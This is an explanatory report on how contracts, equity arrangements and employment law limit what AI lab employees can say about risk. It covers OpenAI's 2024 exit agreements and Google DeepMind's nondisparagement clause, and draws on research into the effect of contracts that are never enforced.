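# What employees at AI labs can safely say about risk

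## What decides what an AI lab employee can say about risk?

Employees at AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, often learn of a danger before regulators, customers or the press do. Since 2020, employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have clashed with their employers over whether staff may talk about such dangers. An employee's freedom to speak depends on whom she tells, what she reveals, what contracts she has signed, how much of her wealth her employer can still affect, and how easily the company can dismiss her.

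### What insiders know

Before a lab releases a model, its staff measure what the model can do, look for ways around its safeguards, and decide whether the results are good enough to launch. Outsiders see the release and whatever the company publishes about it. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter from thirteen current and former lab employees, lists what the companies keep to themselves: the capabilities and limits of their systems, whether their protective measures are adequate, and how likely they think different harms are. Since then, a California law, SB 53, has required labs to report to a state office every three months on risks from models that they use internally. But the company writes the report, and an employee may know what it left out.

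In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the research group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say that insiders have a smaller information advantage over outsiders than one might expect. Buck, a well-connected outside researcher, guesses that access to one company's private information would help him about as much as seeing everything semi-public about AI two and a half months early. Company staff he asked gave similar answers, though nobody has done a proper survey. The gap used to be wider. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. Competition now pushes companies to release sooner, but Buck and Anders expect the gap to widen again if one company pulls far enough ahead to stop worrying about its rivals.

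That estimate measures the value of inside information to a researcher, not its value as a warning. A launch can easily go ahead within two and a half months, and some facts never come out, such as a manager's decision to overrule an objection. Buck and Anders rank knowledge of safety work, and of how an organisation reacts to bad news, above knowledge of secret algorithms. Even a sincere, well-placed employee can be wrong because, as they also point out, labs compartmentalise information, so she sees only part of her own company and little of its competitors.

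Judith, an invented researcher, has worked for two and a half years at a privately held lab in California. Her team runs dangerous-capability tests, in this case to measure whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The plan allowed ten days of testing, but Judith learned from an internal message that a director had stopped it on day four to keep the launch date. The early results had shown nothing alarming, but the hardest trials had not begun. The company then released the model and wrote in its safety report that staff had tested it for biological risks, without mentioning the shortened schedule. Judith does not know whether the director had other evidence, perhaps from a similar earlier model, or whether anyone broke a law.

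### Whom she tells and what she reveals

Judith could take this to her manager, post it on an internal forum where hundreds of colleagues would read it, or write to the board. Outside the company, she could approach a third-party evaluator (an organization, such as METR, that a lab allows to examine its models or incidents), a government regulator, or the press and public. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* groups these into three levels: the employer, a government body, and everyone else.

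The risk to her generally rises along that list because each step takes the information further from the company's control. A manager can deal with a complaint quietly, but nobody can take it back once a newspaper has it. Third-party evaluators fall somewhere in the middle, since the company has let them in but they remain outsiders. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees with confidentiality agreements may hold back from external reviewers because they fear breaching their contracts, and suggests that managers spell out what staff may share.

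The order is not strict. Judith's manager may have made the decision in question, and he also influences her pay. The law may protect a report to a regulator but not the same words on social media. An official internal reporting channel, such as a hotline or a named officer, helps only employees who know about it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a support group for insiders, surveyed employees of leading AI developers and found that most did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, The Cognitive Revolution's write-up of a podcast interview with the group's founder.

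People who do report concerns tend to take them outside their organisation over time. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases dating from 1978 to 2020. Half first reported to someone outside the organisation, and by their last report more than 80% had gone outside.

The second scale is content, where two contract terms matter most. A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, is a contract not to reveal a company's non-public information, whether or not it is flattering. A nondisparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even with true or public facts. Both differ in scope from trade-secret law. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter, counts any non-public fact about a company as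 confidential information. Trade secrets and other intellectual property are the narrower part that would help another organisation copy the company's systems and so take away a competitive advantage. If staff openly say at work that they do not care whether their system treats people fairly, that is confidential but not a trade secret, because it would not help a rival copy the system.

Judith's options, from the least to the most exposed, look like this:

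| Kind of content | What Judith might say | What restricts her |
|---|---|---|
| General opinion about AI risk | Labs rush their dangerous-capability tests | Usually no contract, though colleagues may disapprove |
| Criticism built on public facts | My employer's safety report does not give the length of the tests | A nondisparagement clause, if she has signed one |
| Confidential facts about safety | A director stopped the biology test on day four of ten | Her NDA |
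| Trade secrets | This is how we trained the model | Her NDA and trade-secret law |

What Judith can safely say depends on both scales together. Discussing a trade secret with her manager is part of her job, and she can probably give a journalist her general opinion of AI risk without breaking any contract. She could get into trouble by telling outsiders non-public facts, including the one they would most need to hear from her, that the test stopped on day four.

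The public can also benefit from some of this secrecy. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research organisation, notes that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign powers reproduce it. Judith can report that the test ended early without describing any prompts that get past the model's safeguards. In other cases, it will be harder to report a concern without revealing dangerous details.

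### What speaking can cost

An employee who speaks risks four things: being sued, losing money, losing her job, and losing her standing and influence.

The threat of a lawsuit comes mainly from the contracts. If Judith tells a reporter about day four, her employer can claim that she broke her NDA. Technology companies often write these agreements broadly, and LawAI observes that even a company that doesn't want to silence whistleblowers may do so to be safe. Trade-secret law applies even if she has signed nothing, and wrongfully disclosing a trade secret can lead to criminal charges as well as a civil suit. Employees who leave may also be asked to sign a release of claims, often in return for severance pay, which gives up their right to sue if they believe the company treated them unlawfully. The release doesn't itself stop them from talking, but companies often put it in the same packet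 as a nondisparagement clause.

Much of a lab employee's pay comes as equity, which can be shares, options to buy shares, or units that carry a claim on profits. The employee earns this equity gradually by staying at the company, a process called vesting. Suppose Judith's employer granted her 4,800 shares when she joined, vesting over four years. None vest until the end of her first year, when 1,200 vest at once, and another 100 vest each month after that. After two and a half years, she has 3,000 vested shares and 1,800 unvested ones. If investors last paid $250 a share, her vested shares are worth $750,000 on paper and her unvested shares $450,000.

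If she resigns tomorrow, she normally gives up the 1,800 unvested shares and keeps the 3,000 vested ones. An equity clawback puts the vested shares at risk too. The term covers both cancelling vested equity and holding the power to cancel it. In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a nondisparagement agreement or give up their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

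Even without a clawback, Judith cannot use $750,000 in private shares to pay her rent or her lawyer until somebody can lawfully buy them. No stock exchange lists the shares, and private companies commonly restrict whom an employee may sell to. The usual way to sell is a tender offer, an organised event in which holders of a private company's equity can exchange it for cash. If the lab let her sell 1,000 shares at $250, she would receive $250,000 before tax and still hold 2,000 shares that she could not sell.

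These sales can be very large. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports that OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in a 2026 offer that valued the company at $852 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that an earlier OpenAI sale was open only to people who had spent at least two years at the company. That condition has nothing to do with speech, but a company that decides who may take part in a sale has some leverage over anyone who still owns its shares, including people who left years ago.

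A stock market listing loosens that hold because shareholders can then sell on the open market, although employees often have to wait out a fixed period first. Anthropic (2026) priced its first public share offering at $83 on November 18, 2026, and trading began the next day. On the day of Anthropic's debut, Palazzolo noted in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that OpenAI had not yet listed. Its staff therefore still depended on private sales.

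Money still affects the decision to speak after a company goes public. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, cites model-based estimates that the listing made nearly all of them millionaires on paper, and that as many as 2,800 hold more than $10 million each. A warning that pushed the share price down would cost both the employee who gave it and their colleagues money, which puts pressure on employees to stay quiet even when no contract requires it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* describes a rising company valuation as a possible collective reward that leads employees to censor themselves.

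A job at a US lab is less secure than many readers outside the country would assume. Employment is at will by default in every state except Montana, which means an employer can dismiss someone at any time, for any reason that isn't illegal or for no reason, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. In California, either side can end a job that has no fixed term by giving notice to the other (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 2922*, 2024).

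What an employee can safely say therefore depends heavily on which reasons for dismissal are illegal. Retaliation means punishing someone for raising a concern, for example by firing them, demoting them or cutting their pay. Federal and state laws forbid it for some kinds of concern but leave gaps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that whistleblower protections are generally weaker for private-sector employees, while private companies build most of the large models. An employer can therefore sometimes fire someone in retaliation without breaking the law. The reason for a dismissal is also often disputed. According to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), three people OpenAI fired in 2026 say they lost their jobs for speaking out about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information.

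Standing is the least visible of the four. Judith can keep her job and still become ineffective if her director leaves her out of the meeting about the next launch, or if colleagues who think she might talk to a reporter stop telling her things. For someone who took the job to make AI safer, that may hurt more than losing money. She can also lose standing with other employers. Beri and Baker found harm to career prospects in 43–57% of their 30 cases and retaliation in 57–67%, with ranges because the record was unclear in some cases. Those figures are a poor guide to Judith's own odds because the sample is small, contains no AI lab, and comes from lists of famous whistleblowers, some of whom may be famous partly because their employers treated them badly.

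Judith would not be safe even if she left the lab before speaking. She could no longer lose her job, but she would also have no say in the next launch. Her NDA would normally still bind her, and her 3,000 shares would still give her a financial reason to keep quiet unless she could find a buyer for them.

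## How did OpenAI tie vested equity to silence?

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract that barred them for life from criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the exit agreement on May 17 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), and five days later Vox ran a second story with many of the documents attached. The pressure came from the combination of an agreement that governed employees' equity while they worked at OpenAI and a packet they received when they left.

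### What the equity agreement allowed

OpenAI gave its staff profit units, held through a holding company called Aestas, instead of ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the terms. The standard vesting schedule was the same as Judith's. Technology workers tend to assume that vested equity is theirs, just as last month's salary is.

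Under the Aestas agreement, a departing employee had 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If she missed the deadline, OpenAI would cancel all her units, including the vested ones, with effect from the day she left. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI put more into it than a waiver of lawsuits. The agreement exempted a few rights from the release, such as the right to sue over things that happened after the employee left, but not the right to criticise the company.

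OpenAI could also cancel the vested units of someone it expelled from the holding company on certain grounds, including misconduct amounting to "Cause" and a good-faith judgement that her continued membership would seriously harm the company's interests. Vox described this power as covering anyone OpenAI dismissed. The clause in the Aestas agreement is narrower, since losing one's job alone is not enough, but OpenAI decided whether the grounds applied.

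A third clause let OpenAI buy a former employee's units at any time for their "Fair Market Value". CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that each time staff received units, they had to tell the US tax authority that the grant had a fair market value of $0. Some former employees asked OpenAI whether it could therefore take their units for nothing. They may have worried more than they needed to, because the tax form gave the value on the day of the grant, while the clause referred to the value on the day of the buyout. OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell at $0.

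Finally, OpenAI controlled whether employees could sell their units. Nobody could transfer units without the company's consent. For each tender offer, the manager of Aestas, itself an OpenAI company, set the date, the price and the number of units, and chose who could take part. An employee could therefore keep all her units but never be able to sell them.

### What leavers had to sign

The exit papers from OpenAI (2024) that Vox published open with a letter confirming the employee's resignation. In it, OpenAI told her that she had to sign a release within 60 days to keep her vested units. The release follows the letter and is 25 paragraphs long. Its first paragraph says that she would keep those units in return for signing. OpenAI offered no severance pay or other money.

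In paragraph 14, the nondisparagement clause, the employee promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise also protected the company's officers, directors and investors. It had no exception for true statements and no end date, which is why Piper described it as a lifelong ban. Such a clause could cover even Judith's remark about what her employer's published safety report leaves out.

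In paragraph 10, a departing employee promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever". She could show them to her lawyer, accountant, tax adviser and immediate family, but she was liable if any of them talked. According to Piper, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. The published wording covers the terms and does not clearly extend to the agreement's existence. Still, a former employee could hardly explain her silence without revealing one of the terms. Colleagues who were thinking of leaving could not learn from her what they would be asked to sign, and outsiders could not tell whether she had no complaints or had agreed not to voice any.

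If OpenAI proved that someone who signed had breached the agreement, it could still take back their units under paragraph 11 and also claim damages and its legal costs. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this left signers with unlimited personal liability, so that someone who wrote a critical blog post might in principle owe more than they owned. Disputes went to private arbitration instead of a public court, and the loser generally had to pay the winner's lawyers.

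Employees also had much less than 60 days, because the release became void if they didn't sign it within seven. Vox found two cases in which OpenAI held people to that deadline. One asked for another week to review the papers, and a company representative replied that OpenAI needed the signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

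One former employee turned down the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers, this time threatening to shut anyone who did not sign out of "future tender events or other liquidity opportunities". Wording that CNBC saw also required sellers to comply with all applicable company policies, "as determined by OpenAI". As Vox pointed out, a company could use this threat to make someone's equity worthless to them in practice and still say truthfully that it had never clawed back anything.

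### What Daniel Kokotajlo was ready to give up

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign the exit papers. In a New York Times story that the NZ Herald carried, he put his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* gives about $2 million. The equity had no public market price, and Kokotajlo said it was unclear how to value it.

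In a forum post, simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work give Kokotajlo money or recognition for refusing. When another commenter asked how much he had passed up, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to a reader that this meant the family would have about $15 left for every $85 he gave up.

If $1.7 million was 85% of the family's wealth, they had about $2 million with the units and about $300,000 without them. Kokotajlo's family would have been more than six times as rich if he had signed than if he refused.

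OpenAI would not have paid any of that difference, because he had already earned the units. A company that buys silence with severance has to pay every person who leaves, which gives it some reason to ask only when it has something to hide, whereas OpenAI could ask everyone at no cost. The arrangement was unusual enough that one commenter in the same discussion assumed Kokotajlo meant unvested equity, and added a correction once the actual terms became known.

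Kokotajlo's refusal preserved only part of his freedom to speak. The NDA he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing confidential facts like Judith's day four, but he could give his opinion of OpenAI and criticise it using public information. He wrote that he wanted to keep that ability for the future, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say, and he was willing to give up $1.7 million to keep it.

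### The apology and the signatures

OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change from the policy as they understood it. When she asked a spokesperson whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On May 18 the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on social media. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said it should never have been there, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

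Vox then published documents that made both accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed the letter notifying departing employees of the 60-day deadline. Altman's signature appears three times at the end of the Aestas agreement of April 10, 2023, which allows units to be canceled. He signed for the manager and, under a power of attorney, for the members.

The case against Kwon's account is stronger than the case against Altman's, because the warning about vested units is one plain sentence in a short letter. Altman's signatures prove that he approved the equity agreement, but not that he had read a clause some fifty pages into it or knew what the company's staff had put into the release. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge and did not get a direct answer. The public documents don't settle whether he approved terms that threatened employees'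 vested equity without noticing or knew more than he admitted.

Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, in a message quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI also said it would stop enforcing the nondisparagement clauses and any promises not to recruit former colleagues, according to CNBC's account of the memo, reproduced in *OpenAI Fallout*. The company removed nondisparagement from its standard exit papers.

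The company made one exception, for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI has also promised not to criticise the employee. There is a reason to treat these differently, since OpenAI would otherwise free the employee while staying bound itself. But the exception means the release did not cover everyone. Bloomberg reported that it applied to a majority of former employees, so an outsider can't infer from the memo that any particular person who left OpenAI is now free to criticise it.

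OpenAI is not known to have taken anyone's vested equity. Piper initially reported that Kokotajlo had to surrender his, but the company's later assurance covered people who had refused to sign, so by OpenAI's account he kept his units. The papers document that OpenAI had the power to take vested equity and used that threat to get signatures.

### Who could sell after the apology

The May memo did not settle who could take part in tender offers. In late May, an unnamed former employee asked OpenAI whether it would exclude anyone from a sale and under what circumstances. He had not received an answer when CNBC reported on the matter in June. OpenAI told CNBC that all eligible current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure".

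Former employees got the same price as current employees but had less opportunity to sell. In at least two earlier sales, they could sell up to $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. They also usually had to wait months longer. Those who had gone to a competitor could not join the official offers at all and had to sell in separate deals. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid delaying the sale for current staff, and did not want to give rivals the financial data it had to share with everyone in the same offer. These reasons are plausible and unrelated to criticism, but the restrictions still left former employees dependent on a company they might want to criticise.

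Later that month, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), OpenAI set the same sales limit for current and former employees, let people at competitors take part, and promised not to enforce the clause that allowed forced buyouts. Current staff would still come first if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

Former employees were able to sell shares under the new rules. Fortune (2024) noted that an offer that December could be open to Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI and now helped run its competitor Anthropic. More than 600 current and former employees took part in a $6.6 billion sale in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Neither report covers whether vocal critics had equal access, but the Anthropic leaders' possible eligibility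 suggests that OpenAI had stopped using the sales to punish people for where they went to work.

### Why people signed a contract that might not hold

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". That alone doesn't make it unlawful, but a commenter on *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* used contract law to give reasons to doubt that OpenAI could enforce the agreement. In a contract, each side generally has to give something, and both have to agree to the same terms. Employees had agreed in advance to sign a general release, but the commenter thought nothing had warned them that it would include a lifelong ban on criticism. And if an employee already owned the units, OpenAI gave her nothing new by letting her keep them.

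The commenter had not seen the contracts and was not relying on California law. OpenAI could also have argued from the Aestas agreement that the units were never unconditionally the employee's, since they always depended on a release that the company found acceptable. A judge or arbitrator would have had to decide whether an "acceptable" release could include a gag for life, but OpenAI dropped the clause before any known ruling.

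OpenAI had a stronger legal basis for threatening to exclude people from tender offers. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball", but that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over how they buy back equity. Two other lawyers, whom CNBC did not name, were more critical of how OpenAI treated people who had joined competitors. One thought those people had a plausible legal claim because the Federal Trade Commission had just voted to ban agreements that penalise workers for taking a job with a rival. That argument would not have helped someone excluded for criticising the company.

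Most former employees gave in to the pressure, according to Vox. Suppose that someone with $1.7 million in units, as Kokotajlo had, thought there was a 90% chance that OpenAI would back down or lose. Refusing to sign would still carry an expected loss of $170,000, before legal fees, in return for keeping a right to criticise that she might never want to use. Signing cost nothing that day. She had a week to decide, which might not be long enough to find a suitable lawyer. The secrecy term also made it hard to find out whether anyone had refused before her and what had happened to them. Under those conditions, a clause can affect what people do even if a court would throw it out.

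### The complaint to the SEC

By the summer of 2024, the dispute had moved on to whether OpenAI's contracts also discouraged people from going to the authorities. One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, then sent its chair a seven-page letter on July 1. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) first reported the letter. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could have led to penalties for workers who raised concerns with federal regulators. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency.

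*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, went further and said the contracts "block employees" from raising legitimate concerns with federal regulators. The exit papers that Vox published do not support so strong a claim, because paragraph 5 allowed the employee to give information to any state or federal agency and take part in its investigations.

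Other parts of the same papers could easily have discouraged her from going to an agency. In paragraph 5 she also gave up any money that an agency might recover on her behalf. Paragraph 12 forbade her to disclose proprietary information, including the company's "practices" and "philosophies", without written consent from the chief operating officer, and it did not repeat the exception for agencies. In the release she also gave up her existing claims for retaliation and whistleblowing, as far as the law allowed. A lawyer would probably have told her that she could still talk to the SEC, but someone reading the papers alone, with a week to sign, might well have concluded that she couldn't. The complaint also covered agreements other than the exit papers, and their wording may have been stricter.

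Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa obtained the whistleblowers' letter. The Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that he said OpenAI's policies appeared to have a chilling effect, meaning that people hold back lawful speech for fear of the consequences. He was also concerned about whether whistleblowers could receive the compensation due to them. On August 1, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators that the law protects from retaliation.

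OpenAI had by then removed the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and a spokesperson had said in June that employees could raise concerns through an anonymous hotline. The complaint was about access to regulators, which neither the clause's removal nor the hotline addresses. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. It normally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it looked into the complaint and found nothing wrong or never opened a case.

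## Does a nondisparagement clause silence people if it is never enforced?

When OpenAI promised in 2024 to stop enforcing its nondisparagement clauses, it also removed them from its standard exit papers. In November 2026 Google made a similar promise to staff at Google DeepMind, its AI lab in London, but left the clause in the contracts they had already signed. Some staff say the clause will keep discouraging them from speaking for as long as it is in their contracts. Research on other kinds of workers suggests they are right, though nobody has measured the effect at an AI lab.

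### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

The Washington Post revealed on November 3, 2026 that some of DeepMind's London employees have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google even after they leave. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the newspaper had reviewed one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Many staff had to sign the clause to get the job, Wilkins (2026) writes in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. They therefore agreed to it before they started work, whereas OpenAI presented its clause to departing employees, who at least knew what they might want to criticise.

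The dispute began with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing electricity more efficiently. She resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She objected most to Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israel, and to a classified agreement with the Pentagon from April 2026. The press had already covered both, so she could make her case without revealing any secrets, but the nondisparagement clause still forbade her from making it.

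Liguori told the BBC that she had decided to disregard the restriction, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). In an interview for Breese's *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026), she said she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but "being sued by Google is different".

That October, a second DeepMind researcher resigned over military work. The two departures led UK colleagues to check their own contracts for the same clause, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Some had presumably forgotten or never noticed it. Dozens joined an internal discussion, where a few compared the situation to George Orwell's *1984*, and staff began petitioning their managers to remove the clause.

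A Google executive then told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised the company. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently changed its contracts for new hires so that the ban on criticism ended when they left. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes the spokesperson as saying that the company has "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Google did not change the existing contracts, and it has not disclosed how many people they cover.

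Google's promise protects only former employees who criticise the company in public. The new contracts apparently still restrict current employees. The promise also does not affect confidentiality agreements, and a later executive could withdraw it more easily than Google could put a deleted clause back into hundreds of contracts.

One of the anonymous employees said that if Google can't enforce the clause, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google's lawyers may simply have dealt with new hires first because changing a template is easier than amending signed contracts. But OpenAI released most of its former employees by sending them a message, so releasing people from the clause need not take long. On December 1, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google was looking to amend the old contracts as well, but she didn't say how she knew.

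### Clauses at other AI companies

According to Steinhorn, Liguori looked into other leading labs and concluded that none had such a restrictive clause. That is hard to check because the labs seldom publish their contracts, and outsiders have mostly learned about them from disputes.

Anthropic used nondisparagement clauses until 2024. That June, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that he knew from private information that Anthropic had asked employees to sign such clauses and keep them confidential. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied in July that the company had included the clauses by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US, had never tied them to vested equity, and had been removing them since June 1. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against anyone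 who raised safety concerns.

This left open whether former employees could criticise Anthropic on other subjects, such as its lobbying or treatment of staff. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one of the agreements, asked about this in the same discussion and later reported that Anthropic had released him from the whole clause.

Meta went to arbitration over a nondisparagement clause that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, had accepted in her 2017 severance agreement. After she published a memoir criticizing the company in March 2025, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it. The agreement set damages at $50,000 for each breach, although Meta said later that year that she had not had to pay anything. The memoir is not mainly about AI, but a Meta researcher who has signed similar terms has good reason to take them seriously.

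Microsoft announced in June 2022 that its US settlement and separation agreements would no longer stop workers from disclosing conduct they believed to be illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation, sexual assault or wage violations. That list does not include warnings about a dangerous but lawful AI model. xAI's standard terms do not appear to be public.

### Do people obey a clause that no court would enforce?

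The best evidence comes from another contract term, the noncompete clause, which bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. Some US states enforce these clauses and others, including California, do not. Employers use them in both groups of states, so researchers can see whether people behave differently when the clause has no legal force.

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) uses a national survey of about 11,500 people in the US labour force. People with noncompetes changed jobs less, and were more likely to avoid competitors when they did move, whether or not their state enforced the clause. Even in states that did not enforce noncompetes, employees often named the clause as an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer.

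An earlier draft, *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2018), reports that employees without a noncompete put their chance of leaving for a competitor within a year at 12.8% on average. Otherwise similar employees with a noncompete put it about 2.5 percentage points lower, and the gap did not depend on how strictly the state enforced noncompetes.

Employees' beliefs mattered more than the law. Those who expected their employer to sue and win were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of the clause. A reminder from the employer was associated with a 39-point increase in that likelihood, and the link with beliefs became much weaker once the researchers accounted for reminders. An employer may therefore be able to deter employees by occasionally mentioning the contract, without suing anyone.

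A survey like this can't prove that the clauses caused the difference. Companies that use noncompetes might also be better places to work, which would keep people there anyway. Two-thirds of those who had ever signed a noncompete said it had never affected a decision to stay or leave, though some may never have had an offer it prohibited.

*Clause and Effect*, by Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, tested the causal effect of noncompetes with an experiment. Two finance firms made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, with noncompetes randomly included in some of the contracts. Removing the clause increased movement between competing employers by 36–52%. Many of the recruiters seemed not to know about their noncompete until the firm contacted them after the job had ended.

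People cannot obey a clause they don't know about, so some DeepMind staff may have felt freer to criticise Google before October 2026 than after colleagues told them to check their contracts. Google's promise should make them feel freer, because a lawsuit would seem less likely.

Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees' beliefs about whether noncompetes were enforceable had little to do with their state's law. About 75% of employees in states that enforce noncompetes thought the clauses were enforceable, as did about 70% in states that don't, according to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. Prescott and Starr then told employees whether their own clause was enforceable. This changed what they believed and what they expected to do, but an unenforceable noncompete still counted in their decision about whether to take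 a new job.

Google's assurance ought to be more convincing than the general statement about the law in that experiment, because it comes from the company that would have to bring the lawsuit. But it depends on Google's goodwill, unlike a court's refusal to enforce a clause. UK law makes some gagging terms void for certain kinds of disclosure, but an employee who is unsure whether her criticism qualifies has to rely on what Google said.

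A nondisparagement clause may also work better than a noncompete, because someone who ignores a noncompete gets a job she wants, while someone who criticises her former employer usually gets nothing and the benefit goes to the public. Suppose Judith had signed a nondisparagement clause and thought that writing a critical blog post carried a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost her $300,000. Her expected loss would be $3,000, which many people would not pay to publish a blog post. However, she could publish it anonymously, whereas a new job is hard to hide for long.

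### What workers disclosed after three states narrowed NDAs

A second line of research looks at speech directly. After the #MeToo movement exposed how companies used secrecy agreements to hide sexual harassment, California, New Jersey and Illinois barred employers from using contracts to conceal unlawful conduct at work. The laws took effect in 2019 and 2020. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, in *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, studied the laws' effect on reviews on Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers. They count both confidentiality agreements and nondisparagement clauses as nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), since companies often put the two in the same document.

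They compared reviews before and after the laws, in those three states and in states whose laws had not changed. Something unrelated might also have changed in the three states, so they compared industries too. If the contracts had been keeping people quiet, reviews should have changed most in industries where NDAs were most common. An early draft, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr's *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), reports that NDAs cover about 70% of workers in professional, scientific and technical services but only 41% in construction.

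The average rating fell by about 6%, mostly because of lower ratings for firms that already had poor ones, according to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more in the section on a company's drawbacks but no more than before in the section on its good points, as one would expect if the contracts had been holding back complaints.

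According to the 2022 draft, workers also became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, a sign that they were less afraid of retaliation. But the laws banned retaliation as well as narrowing the contracts, so the contracts may not explain all of the change.

Sockin and colleagues also attributed 20–30% of the effects to news coverage of NDAs around the time the laws passed. They found a similar, temporary drop in ratings after the scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein, more than a year before any of the laws took effect. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs, which gives some reason to doubt that ratings fell because workplaces got worse.

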